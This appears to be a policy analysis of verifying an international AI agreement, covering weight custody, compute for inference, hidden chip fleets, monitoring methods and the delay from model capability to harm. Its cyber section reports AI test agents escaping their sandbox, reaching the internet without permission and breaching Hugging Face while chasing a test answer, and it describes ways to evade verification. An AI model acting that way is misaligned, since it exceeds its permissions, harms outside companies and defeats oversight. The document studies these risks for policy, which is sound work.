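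Under Plan A, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its new ones in Canada. Neither country could defend a site so close to its rival, but each could destroy its own machines before the rival captured them. Both would then fall back on "cold storage", a reserve agreed in advance, with less computing power than the two had been using, divided roughly according to the balance between them before the deal. The reserve could also include the weights of models whose developers had given up some performance for safety, and chips with such a model built permanently into their circuits.

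Each side therefore knows what it and its rival would have left if the deal collapsed, which should weaken the temptation to seize everything first. Secret copies of the stored models would do little harm, since both sides are entitled to use them. The danger is that one side might leave the deal with something better than the reserve, such as the weights of a stronger model it had trained in Mongolia and sent home on a drive. Destroying the data centres wouldn't remove that drive, but it would remove most of the chips that could use those weights. The project's own estimate allows for a state having hidden a small share of the world's chips.

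The blogger Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that such verification still requires trust, because the two states would have to believe each other's initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. He adds that monitoring can't give a state a reason to stay in an agreement when technology or leaders change. The point about declarations matters for cold storage, because a state that understated its chips at the start would have more than its agreed share at the end. The point about staying in the agreement is an argument for a reserve, which is meant to make a state's departure less dangerous.

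### Seals, shipments and the fuel bank

These schemes borrow from nuclear practice. The IAEA uses more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last inspection. If the container held 25 kg of uranium and the seal is intact, that uranium is not in a bomb. An inspector could seal a safe containing a drive and tell just as reliably whether anyone had opened it, but the seal would not detect a copy of the weights on another drive.

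Shipping material abroad has the same limitation. In December 2015 Iran sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia under the nuclear deal. Its breakout time grew because that uranium was no longer in Iran. A developer that sent its weights to Geneva would lose no capability unless it also gave up its own copies.

The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank is a better precedent. Since 2019 the agency has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a country in good standing can buy if its normal supply fails. The reserve is meant to reassure countries that they can run power stations without building their own enrichment plants. An international body could offer something similar for AI by running an approved model on its own chips and letting member states use it. A state with dependable access to a good model would have less reason to train one in secret. The body should keep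 the weights and give states only the model's answers, because a reactor uses up the fuel it is sold, but weights can't be taken back once they are released.

Custody of weights works only if it begins before an uncontrolled copy exists. It is almost useless against a secret run, because the developer has had readable weights since the first checkpoint. It can help a great deal when the run took place in a declared data centre with encryption from the start. If inspectors discover a month after such a run that the operator understated its compute, or that the model can do something nobody expected, the other parties can still refuse to unlock it or destroy their shares, and the delay has done little harm. Detection after completion can therefore still come in time, although no existing hardware can yet be trusted to hold such a model against a determined state.

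### Who guards the store

A body that held the world's most capable models would be powerful, and some people would fear it more than the companies that hold them now. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their treaty, such as centralised AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers, could serve an authoritarian government. They suggest limiting this danger through multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency. They also argue that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

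That reply depends on expecting superintelligence fairly soon. Someone who doesn't would compare the store with today's situation, in which several competing companies have strong models and none has all of them. To them, a split key is a more convincing safeguard, since no single official could open the store. But who holds the shares still matters. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China initially make up the council that appoints and can remove the technical body's head, and each can veto the body's decisions. A third country might reasonably see the body's share as belonging to those two. If there were seven shareholders and any four were needed to open the store, no two or three governments could open it by themselves.

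A store would also attract every major intelligence service. Gekker and colleagues warn that no commercial testing service can fully imitate the best-resourced states, so the store's operators would struggle to find out whether their defences were good enough. If the store held readable copies of many companies' models, one successful theft would be worse than any theft from a single company. Storing only encrypted files, with shares of the keys held in several countries, would force a thief to break into several other places as well. Leaving the weights with developers isn't very safe either, since at least one leading developer's own security standard doesn't cover a determined foreign intelligence service.

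## The computing power needed to use a trained model

A trained model needs chips to run, so a violator's computing power limits what it can do with the model. One person seeking advice needs a single server, while an organisation that wants a million copies working at once needs an enormous data centre or many small ones. Barnett is right that a few GPUs can run a model that took thousands to train, but they are enough only for small-scale use.

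### How many copies a group of chips can run

The basic calculation is short:

copies running at once = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

A copy here means one independent stream of work, such as an agent writing a program. Copies can share one set of weights, because a chip that has fetched a weight from memory can apply it to many requests before fetching the next. But running even one copy requires enough chips to hold the whole model.

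Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral published in October 2026, is a good test case. It has about 1.05 trillion weights, of which roughly 49 billion are active for any one token, according to CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026). It is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only a few of its specialised blocks. The chips must store all the weights but calculate with only about 5 percent of them for each token.

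The memory needed to hold a model's weights sets the minimum hardware for running it. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the model's file takes up about 610 GB at four bits per weight, and that Mistral asks for four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips to run it. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) recommends an eight-GPU server with over 1 TB of GPU memory. Four B200s have 768 GB of memory and are about as fast as ten H100s, so MIRI's revised draft treaty would not require them to be registered.

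Speed per chip is harder to estimate. One guide is the price of output, which Lautier gives as $2.10 per million tokens. At that price, a chip that rents for $3 an hour has to generate about 1.4 million tokens an hour, or 400 a second, to cover its rent. This is only a rough guide because the company may be selling below cost or well above it, and customers also pay for the text they send in.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a blog post on verification, implies a lower figure of about 60 tokens per second per chip. It puts Google at 480 trillion tokens a month on roughly 3 million H100-equivalents (chips with the combined speed of that many H100s) in late 2025. The average includes chips that were training models or sitting idle, and Google runs different models, so a violator who used every chip for inference would probably do better. Both figures are far below the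 theoretical limit. Each active weight takes about two operations per token, so an H100 at full speed could process around 10,000 tokens a second, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for memory.

The table uses both speeds and an assumed output of 40 tokens (about 30 words) a second per copy. Power is 1.3 kilowatts per H100, based on Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 130 megawatts (MW) for 100,000 chips.

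| Copies at once | H100s needed at 400 tokens per second each | H100s needed at 60 tokens per second each | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Four B200s, to hold the weights | Four B200s, to hold the weights | A few kilowatts |
| A thousand | 100 | 670 | 0.13 to 0.9 MW |
| A million | 100,000 | 670,000 | 130 to 870 MW |

The four chips in the first row could serve between 6 and 40 copies, so a violator who can run one copy can usually run several. Any of these figures could be a few times too high or too low. Copies that work through long documents each need more memory, which would raise the number of chips required. A violator could run four times as many copies at a quarter of the speed, but the copies would get no more work done in total.

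The cluster that trained a model can usually run many copies of it. According to Lautier, Large 4 was trained on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they could run between 5,700 and 38,000 copies.

### Which harms need a fleet

Advising a single attacker takes the least computing power. A person planning a crime might ask for a few thousand words a day, which any machine that can hold the model can generate. Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer’s $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s* describes a machine that runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a smaller open model, at up to 184 tokens a second when writing code. On one coding test that Mistral reports, this model scored 19.3 percent against Large 4's 19.7. No plausible monitoring of computing power would find this machine. The V100 dates from 2018, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave legacy chips out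 of the system of controls they analyse.

A single server could also run an attack on one company's network. In AISI's simulated network attack, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. If an attempt takes 50 million, four chips producing 400 tokens a second each could generate them in about nine hours if enough copies of the model shared the work. At the lower speed, it would take about 58 hours.

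A campaign against 10,000 networks a month, with one such attempt on each, would need about 480 chips at the higher speed and 3,200 at the lower. With ten attempts on each network, it would need between 4,800 and 32,000. Outsiders would be likely to notice a site only in the upper part of that range, so a mass cyberattack is a less reliable trigger for detection than its scale suggests. These estimates hold only if the model is good enough to succeed and the attackers have people who can use what it finds.

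Automating AI research takes more computing power. A copy of a model can work around the clock, so a thousand copies put in as many hours a week as about 4,200 full-time employees. They could run on 100 to 670 chips. But they would also need chips to test their ideas, and such experiments take up most of the research compute at the companies that Epoch AI has studied. A violator with 1,000 chips could run enough copies to staff a large laboratory, but the copies would have to wait for chips to run their experiments. To do research at the pace of a leading company, the violator would need a chip supply closer to that company's.

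### How large a hidden fleet could be

The visibility of these fleets depends mostly on how many chips are in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. Such a site draws about 10 MW and needs rows of cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In a test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

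Deliberate concealment makes computing sites harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. A government could also hide a site's electricity use by generating power off the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

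Inference is also easier than training to spread across many sites, because copies of a model don't need to exchange much data with one another. A violator could divide 100,000 chips among a thousand containers, each of which would look like a refrigerated warehouse or a telephone exchange. This would require many technicians and a lot of secrecy. Monitors would be more likely to detect such a fleet by noticing that the chips are missing than by looking for the containers.

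Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total. Many of those chips are probably running ordinary commercial work, and China could declare them under an agreement, but the other parties would have few independent ways to check whether the declaration was complete.

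The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a competently run covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. Half a percent of 20.2 million chips is about 100,000. Under the table's assumptions, those chips could run a million copies of Mistral Large 4, or 150,000 at the lower speed, but that would leave none for experiments.

The project's *AI 2040* scenario is set a few years ahead, when there is much more compute to divert. Its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That fleet could run between 750,000 and 5 million copies of today's model. Lawful AI research in the scenario uses about half of the 200 million, roughly 200 times as much as the covert project has.

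These are the authors' judgments, and no one can test them against a known case. One team member thinks a covert American effort could be about as large, but says the team has studied it less closely and that the chance of either country attempting one may be low. He estimates an overall risk of around 20 percent that a covert project overtakes the agreement or comes close enough to force the other side to respond.

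*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses a higher share of a smaller total. It notes that intelligence agencies have historically counted hidden weapons such as tanks and warheads with a median error of 15 percent. According to the paper, chips are probably easier to count than missiles, but it would still be hard to know whether China had hidden 5 percent of its compute. If 660,000 chips are a third of China's total, 5 percent is also about 100,000. Both figures are guesses, but 100,000 chips is a reasonable number for defenders to plan around until there is a better estimate.

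### Inspecting the models that data centres run

An agreement could require every model that a large data centre runs to have a declared training history. A violator whose secret training run went undetected would then face another inspection when it tried to use the model at scale. Baker and colleagues consider rules on large-scale deployment alongside rules on training for similar reasons. If the inspection worked, the violator could run the model only on hidden chips, and the number of copies it could run would depend on how many chips it had hidden.

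The check would use the same tools as the search for hidden training: network taps, reruns of sampled work and accounts of chip time. The operator would declare which model each server runs. If a server ran a different model, its answers wouldn't match those from a rerun on the declared model.

Rerunning a request on a different machine can give a different answer even with the same model, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. Until recently, an operator could therefore blame any mismatch on rounding, or hide messages in the differences. Statistical checks can limit how much data escapes this way but can't reduce it to zero. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting outputs to the last bit on four Nvidia chip models from different generations. A site using another manufacturer's chips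 would need a separate demonstration.

The taps in the design by Cankaya and colleagues make it harder to carry the results of hidden work out of a data centre, but they don't directly prevent the work. Cankaya and colleagues leave others to rerun samples and search the building for secret communication devices. Taps should hinder a cyberattack, because it has to send traffic out. Research is harder to contain, because a team could run a forbidden model inside the site for months and leave each evening with the useful findings in their heads.

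Accounting for chip time is the least developed part. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that any one of several measures would be enough to slow secret training on declared chips. One is to account for more than 95 percent of a site's computation. Another is to wipe the servers' memory every few minutes. A third is to rerun outputs so accurately that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could carry hidden data, whereas existing prototypes allow about 1 percent. The paper reports no known prototype that reached any of these levels. A later note by the same author is more hopeful and forecasts prototypes of some of the measures within a few months.

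Even the 95 percent standard is too loose to catch a forbidden model in use. A company with 3 million H100-equivalents, as Google had, could meet it with 150,000 chips unaccounted for, more than the covert fleet described above. Under the table's assumptions, those chips could run between 225,000 and 1.5 million copies of the model. To limit a violator more than the difficulty of hiding chips already does, a second checkpoint would have to account for well over 99 percent of the largest operators' computation.

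Power meters are cheaper and less intrusive, and recent results with them are good, but they serve a different purpose, which is to distinguish training from other work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter outside the chips can detect training hidden within declared inference, usually within a day. The best evasion method found was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, and it needed 93 percent more compute to train an equally good model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that a program reading the current each chip draws can tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on kinds of model it had not seen before.

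A government that detects a forbidden run late, though, has to find forbidden inference, which looks much like permitted inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads* also tests a stricter method, in which the verifier first records the electrical signature of the permitted work and then flags any departure from it. This might expose a model with a very different design, but it would probably miss a forbidden model built like the permitted one. An operator could also spoil the reference signature by running other work during the recording. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) adds that a power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared computation took place, and that the operator controls the number formats, clock speeds and idle states that determine how much power a given calculation uses. The verifier therefore needs to rerun samples of the declared work, with the meter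 as a supplement.

None of this applies to a model whose weights are already public. Nobody would have reason to hide it, and no inspector would be checking a person who runs it on a single server.

### Cheaper inference weakens the check

The number of chips in the table will fall. vLLM (2026), a project that makes widely used software for running models, reports with Nvidia that each chip in the new Vera Rubin system produces 7.8 times as much output as a chip in the GB200 system on a test of AI agents, at the same response speed. This is an early result from a single test, and Nvidia has an interest in it. Most of the gain should also show up in a treaty's count of H100-equivalents, because the new chip does about five times as many low-precision operations per second and would count for about five times as much. The count would leave out the remaining factor of about 1.6.

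Electricity use, one of the main things outsiders can observe, falls too. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, the power needed for a million copies would fall from 130 MW to 10 MW in five and a half years, and 10 MW is the size at which data centres start to become hard to track by satellite.

Models also need fewer tokens for the same work. Mistral reports that Large 4 uses 47 percent fewer tokens per coding task than GLM-5.3 at about the same score, which would nearly double the number of tasks a chip could complete. Some of the savings will go into longer reasoning, which makes models more capable, but a violator could choose to run more tasks instead.

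Compression also lowers the minimum. Enthusiasts have compressed Large 4 to between 302 and 378 GB, small enough for a desktop Mac with 512 GB of memory. However, Lautier points out that nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the model loses.

An agreement could inspect smaller sites each year, as it would have to do for training, but the number of sites rises steeply as the size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. By the table's faster figure, 100 H100s can already run a thousand copies.

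## From model capability to large-scale harm: the real-world obstacles

A violator with a working model and enough chips to run it hasn't yet harmed anyone or gained anything. The fifth premise of the late-detection argument is that serious harm or lasting advantage would follow before others could respond. How soon either would follow depends mostly on how much of the remaining work happens outside a computer. A cyberattack may need little more than a network connection, but a biological weapon needs a laboratory, and a stronger economy needs millions of people to change how they work.

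### Biology

Explaining a laboratory procedure is easier than carrying it out. Much of the skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practising or watching others and seldom write it down. A beginner may therefore be unable to perform a procedure even if a model has described every step correctly.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help with this. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Each could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between late June and late August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the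 filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training but no other teaching. They had to work out what materials they needed and pick them from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

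Only four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks, a difference too small to be meaningful in groups of this size. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other, and did so about six days sooner. Even that difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance.

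Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that a person with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a person without one. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean the model slightly hindered people, to 2.62. People with models also got further before failing, and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

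The models were most useful for step-by-step instructions. They did worse on a task that required exact genetic sequences and matching materials, where they often gave wrong answers. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but asked for the correct ones about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show the physical technique. Participants who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

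This is weak evidence that models made no difference, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is more informative about the upper limit of the effect. Mid-2025 models probably didn't make a typical novice more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a task.

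The trial probably understates what a model could do for a novice today. All the models it used are more than a year old, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, and they mention newer models trained specifically for biology.

It also understates the obstacles. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. A weapon would also require a dangerous agent, enough of it, and some way of spreading it, none of which the tasks covered. A better model can advise on all this work, but people still have to do it.

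A state with trained biologists, laboratories and suppliers already has most of what the novices lacked, so Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is more relevant to it than the trial. In the card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached its "CB-1" level, which concerns the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2", which concerns new ones. The company said this judgment was much less clear than it had been for previous models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

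A violator's own model would have no such safeguards, so the version that worried Anthropic is the right comparison. But the company's statement is a judgment about its own product, and "significantly" doesn't translate into a number of months.

Even with everything supplied, 94 percent of the participants did not succeed within eight weeks. A group of novices starting from nothing would probably need many months, and most such groups would fail. No public source estimates how long a state would need. The physical work would probably take at least months, and years for a state without an existing programme. The IAEA assumes that a state diverting uranium has already prepared everything else, and a cautious government would assume the same of a state with a new model. The delay would then be at the low end of that range, because the state could have done much of the laboratory work before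 the model existed.

### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory, because a model with the right tools can carry one out directly. AISI tests this ability on simulated networks called ranges. One range, The Last Ones, is the setting for the 32-step attack on a company network in which GLM-5.2 stalled.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish that range, The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, doubling the success rate without a new model release. The checkpoint was also the first to finish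 Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which four chips running a model like Mistral Large 4 could generate within about five days.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a real target because the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside them, but couldn't say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

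An incident in July 2026 provided evidence from real systems. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the field. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI describes the sequence of events in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

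| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal OpenAI server meant for distributing software |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the software server |
| 4–8 July | The server fails under the agents' activity. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing, and agents get back onto the internet |
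| 9 July | An agent takes control of an application that a customer was running at Modal, another cloud company |
| 11–12 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags suspicious activity. OpenAI begins stopping the tests, connects the agents to Hugging Face and says so publicly |

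The attack was large but inefficient. Roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to METR findings reported in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). But enough succeeded for the agents to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, take full control of at least one, and download four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems.

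Nobody had told the agents to do any of this. They were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI found that many already had the answer. They continued because they had read a public description of the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's version would also check how they had obtained the answer.

The delay on this route, counted from the end of training, can therefore be negative. OpenAI's agents were already getting past its controls during training runs in May, and they broke into two other companies' systems while the models were still being tested. A violator that directed its model at a target would have a simpler job, since OpenAI's agents had to escape from their test environment first. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models broke into real systems during tests before release.

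The damage was limited, though. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its own products and customer data were unaffected. Hugging Face is also probably more exposed than most companies, since its business is to accept files from strangers. The incident shows how quickly a break-in can happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly a violator could disable a power grid or a country's hospitals.

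A campaign on that scale would need many weaknesses in important systems, and current models can find them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, which looks for weaknesses in widely used software, and that repairing them had already become slower than finding them. An attacker with a similar model could compile a similar list without being slowed by repairs.

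But the violator still has to use each weakness to reach a target worth attacking, and some of those targets have staff who watch for intruders. It might also need chips to run thousands of agents at once. A fair estimate of the delay is a few days for an attack on a single poorly defended organisation, or no delay if the violator tried an attack during training. For damage across a country, weeks to months is a guess, and it could easily be too long if the violator had already found its targets with an older model.

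### Military and economic advantage

A violator might want to get ahead of its rivals more than to attack them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that such a lead would come slowly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly over several decades.

They separate four steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, individuals and firms decide to use those products, and finally institutions adapt their structures, rules and habits. Each step can only go so fast. A sudden improvement in models speeds up only the first step, so the economy still won't benefit until the others follow.

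Electrification is their main historical example. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

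Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap in the use of AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are two years old, and use has probably grown since. A product can reach people in a day, but they take much longer to develop the working habits that make it valuable.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that progress will be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades for a cycle of testing and improvement that took the game-playing program AlphaZero hours, because they couldn't let cars learn by crashing. In medicine, a tool that predicted sepsis looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

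If they are right, a state that secretly trained a superior model wouldn't have a superior economy for years, and its rivals would have that time to catch up. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude more broadly that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. If so, governments would have many chances to intervene after a training run ended.

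The Hugging Face break-in challenges that conclusion, because the harm came during development. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent tools and a connection to other machines is already a kind of deployment, and that better controls outside the model would have prevented the incident. OpenAI's account supports the second point, since the company had reduced its safeguards for the tests. But the first point means that deployment begins inside the laboratory, perhaps months before an outsider could intervene.

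A larger objection is that a state or a laboratory can use a model itself without waiting for society to adopt it. Diffusion is slow largely because millions of people and firms decide separately whether to adopt a technology, often with good reasons to wait. An intelligence agency is one organisation, and its director can order it to use a new tool. In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, which handles American signals intelligence, to carry out offensive cyber operations with AI. The US Commerce Department had also ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, citing national security. The reports about the agency are second-hand accounts of secret work, so they don't show how well it went, but the agency evidently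 didn't wait for the wider economy to adopt AI.

A willing organisation can change quickly. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company adopted before February 2025, and more than 80 percent by May 2026. That took fifteen months, whereas factories took decades to switch to electric power. Anthropic is an extreme case, because it makes the tool, employs many programmers, and can test code automatically before using it. An army has few of these advantages.

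The objection is therefore strongest for activities that a small staff can do on computers, such as analysing intercepted messages or planning operations. A state could begin these within weeks of having a reliable model. A broad military lead would also require new weapons, factories to make them, and soldiers trained to use them. A violator could ignore safety regulators, but it would still need reliable systems, because a targeting system that fails in the field would hurt its own side. Building such a lead would realistically take at least a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades is plausible for the full effect on the economy as a whole, although a large economy could gain something useful much sooner.

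### AI research itself

Internal use matters most on the AI research route, because a model's developers can immediately use it to build the next one. Barnett fears that a trained model could drive progress without another large training run, which depends on how much the model speeds up AI research. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in impressing customers and investors but also attached caveats to its own numbers.

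| Measure in *When AI builds itself* | Result | Anthropic's caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Code adopted per engineer per day | Eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Counts quantity, so it almost certainly overstates the gain |
| Research staff's estimates of their own output with Mythos Preview | About four times as much as without AI (median of 130 people, March 2026) | The true figure was probably somewhat lower |
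| Making a small model's training code run faster | About 52 times faster, against about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier | The goal and the scoring were fixed in advance |
| An open research problem in AI safety | Agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap, and two people closed 23 percent in about a week | People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models |
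| Choosing the next step in a research session | Mythos Preview's choice beat the researcher's 64 percent of the time | Anthropic used only moments at which the researcher had gone off course |

The fourfold estimate comes closest of these to measuring research speed, but it relies on people's beliefs about their own work. The 52-fold figure is easier to check, but it measures only how much faster one program ran after the model rewrote it. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the same program four times faster. The 52-fold figure is also easier to misread, because speeding up one program that much doesn't make a laboratory 52 times more productive.

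The same company's June system card gives a much more modest assessment of automated AI research. Anthropic wrote that its new model was still well below the ability of its human engineers, and testing by METR was consistent with that. The two documents can both be right, because a model that can't do an engineer's whole job may still do the parts that took most of the day. According to Anthropic, people were still better at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust.

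Even a real fourfold gain in people's output would not make research four times faster, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose a year-long project spends six months on work that the model makes four times faster and six months waiting for chips. The work would shrink to one and a half months but the waiting would not change, so the project would take seven and a half months. If the model did the work instantly, the project would still take six months.

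In a secret project with few chips, waiting might take 80 percent of the time. The same model would then shorten the project by only 15 percent, so a year's work would take a little over ten months. A violator that had trained its model on a large cluster and still controlled that cluster would be in a better position. Seizing the cluster would therefore slow this route even if the violator kept the weights.

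Whether the gains would compound is the main point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI systems can't remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI by improving their own design. Anthropic responds to a related doubt, that models lack the judgment to choose good research problems. It says most progress consists of enlarging something, seeing what breaks, and fixing it, which it thinks models are now very good at. AI research faces fewer outside obstacles than medicine or war, since it needs no patients, regulators or soldiers. But Anthropic lists shortages of chips and electricity among what could stop the trend, and it says that fully autonomous self-improvement has not happened and isn't inevitable.

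The first benefits come almost immediately. The poll that produced the fourfold estimate took place at most five weeks after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. They already had tools and habits from working with older models, as a violator's staff probably would.

Building a stronger successor takes longer, because it requires experiments and then training. If the work would take a year without AI, a fourfold acceleration would cut it to three months, assuming no waiting for chips. That is the best case for the violator. In the examples that include waiting, the work takes seven to ten months. A better scaffold or a round of further training that uses little compute could produce a smaller improvement sooner.

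### Delay by route

The delays below start when a violator has a model it can rely on. They are rough judgments, except where something has already happened, and the confidence column shows how much evidence supports each.

| Route | Delay after a usable model exists | What mainly sets the delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon, made by novices | Many months, and most attempts would fail | Tacit skill, materials and production | Low to moderate, because the trial tested mid-2025 models |
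| Biological weapon, made by a state with scientists and laboratories | Several months to years | Physical work, and how much of it the state did beforehand | Low, because no public study has measured it |
| Break-in at a poorly defended organisation | None to a few days, and possibly negative | Finding a way in | High, because it happened in July 2026 |
| Cyberattacks that disrupt a whole country | Weeks to months | Active defenders and the number of targets | Low, because AISI's ranges had no defenders |
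| Intelligence work and military planning | Weeks to months | Connecting the model to secret data and learning to trust it | Low, because the evidence is second-hand |
| Broad military superiority | Years | Weapons, factories and training | Moderate, mostly from the history of other technologies |
| Advantage across a whole economy | Years to decades for the full effect | Changes in how firms and institutions work | Moderate, though the best adoption figures are from 2024 |
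| Faster AI research | None to a few weeks | Tools and staff already in place | High that it starts quickly, low on its size |
| A much stronger successor model | Three months to a year or more | Chips for experiments and training | Low, because the speed-up rests on one company's estimates |

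## How much time detection leaves for a response

Detection comes early enough if the delay before it, plus the time other governments need to act, is shorter than the time the violator needs to reach its goal. If a secret project needs ten months to overtake its rivals and they detect it after four, they have six months to complete their response.

Whether detection comes in time depends on the goal of the response as well as on the dates. The same alarm may come too late to prevent a cyberattack on one company but early enough to stop the violator from training a stronger model.

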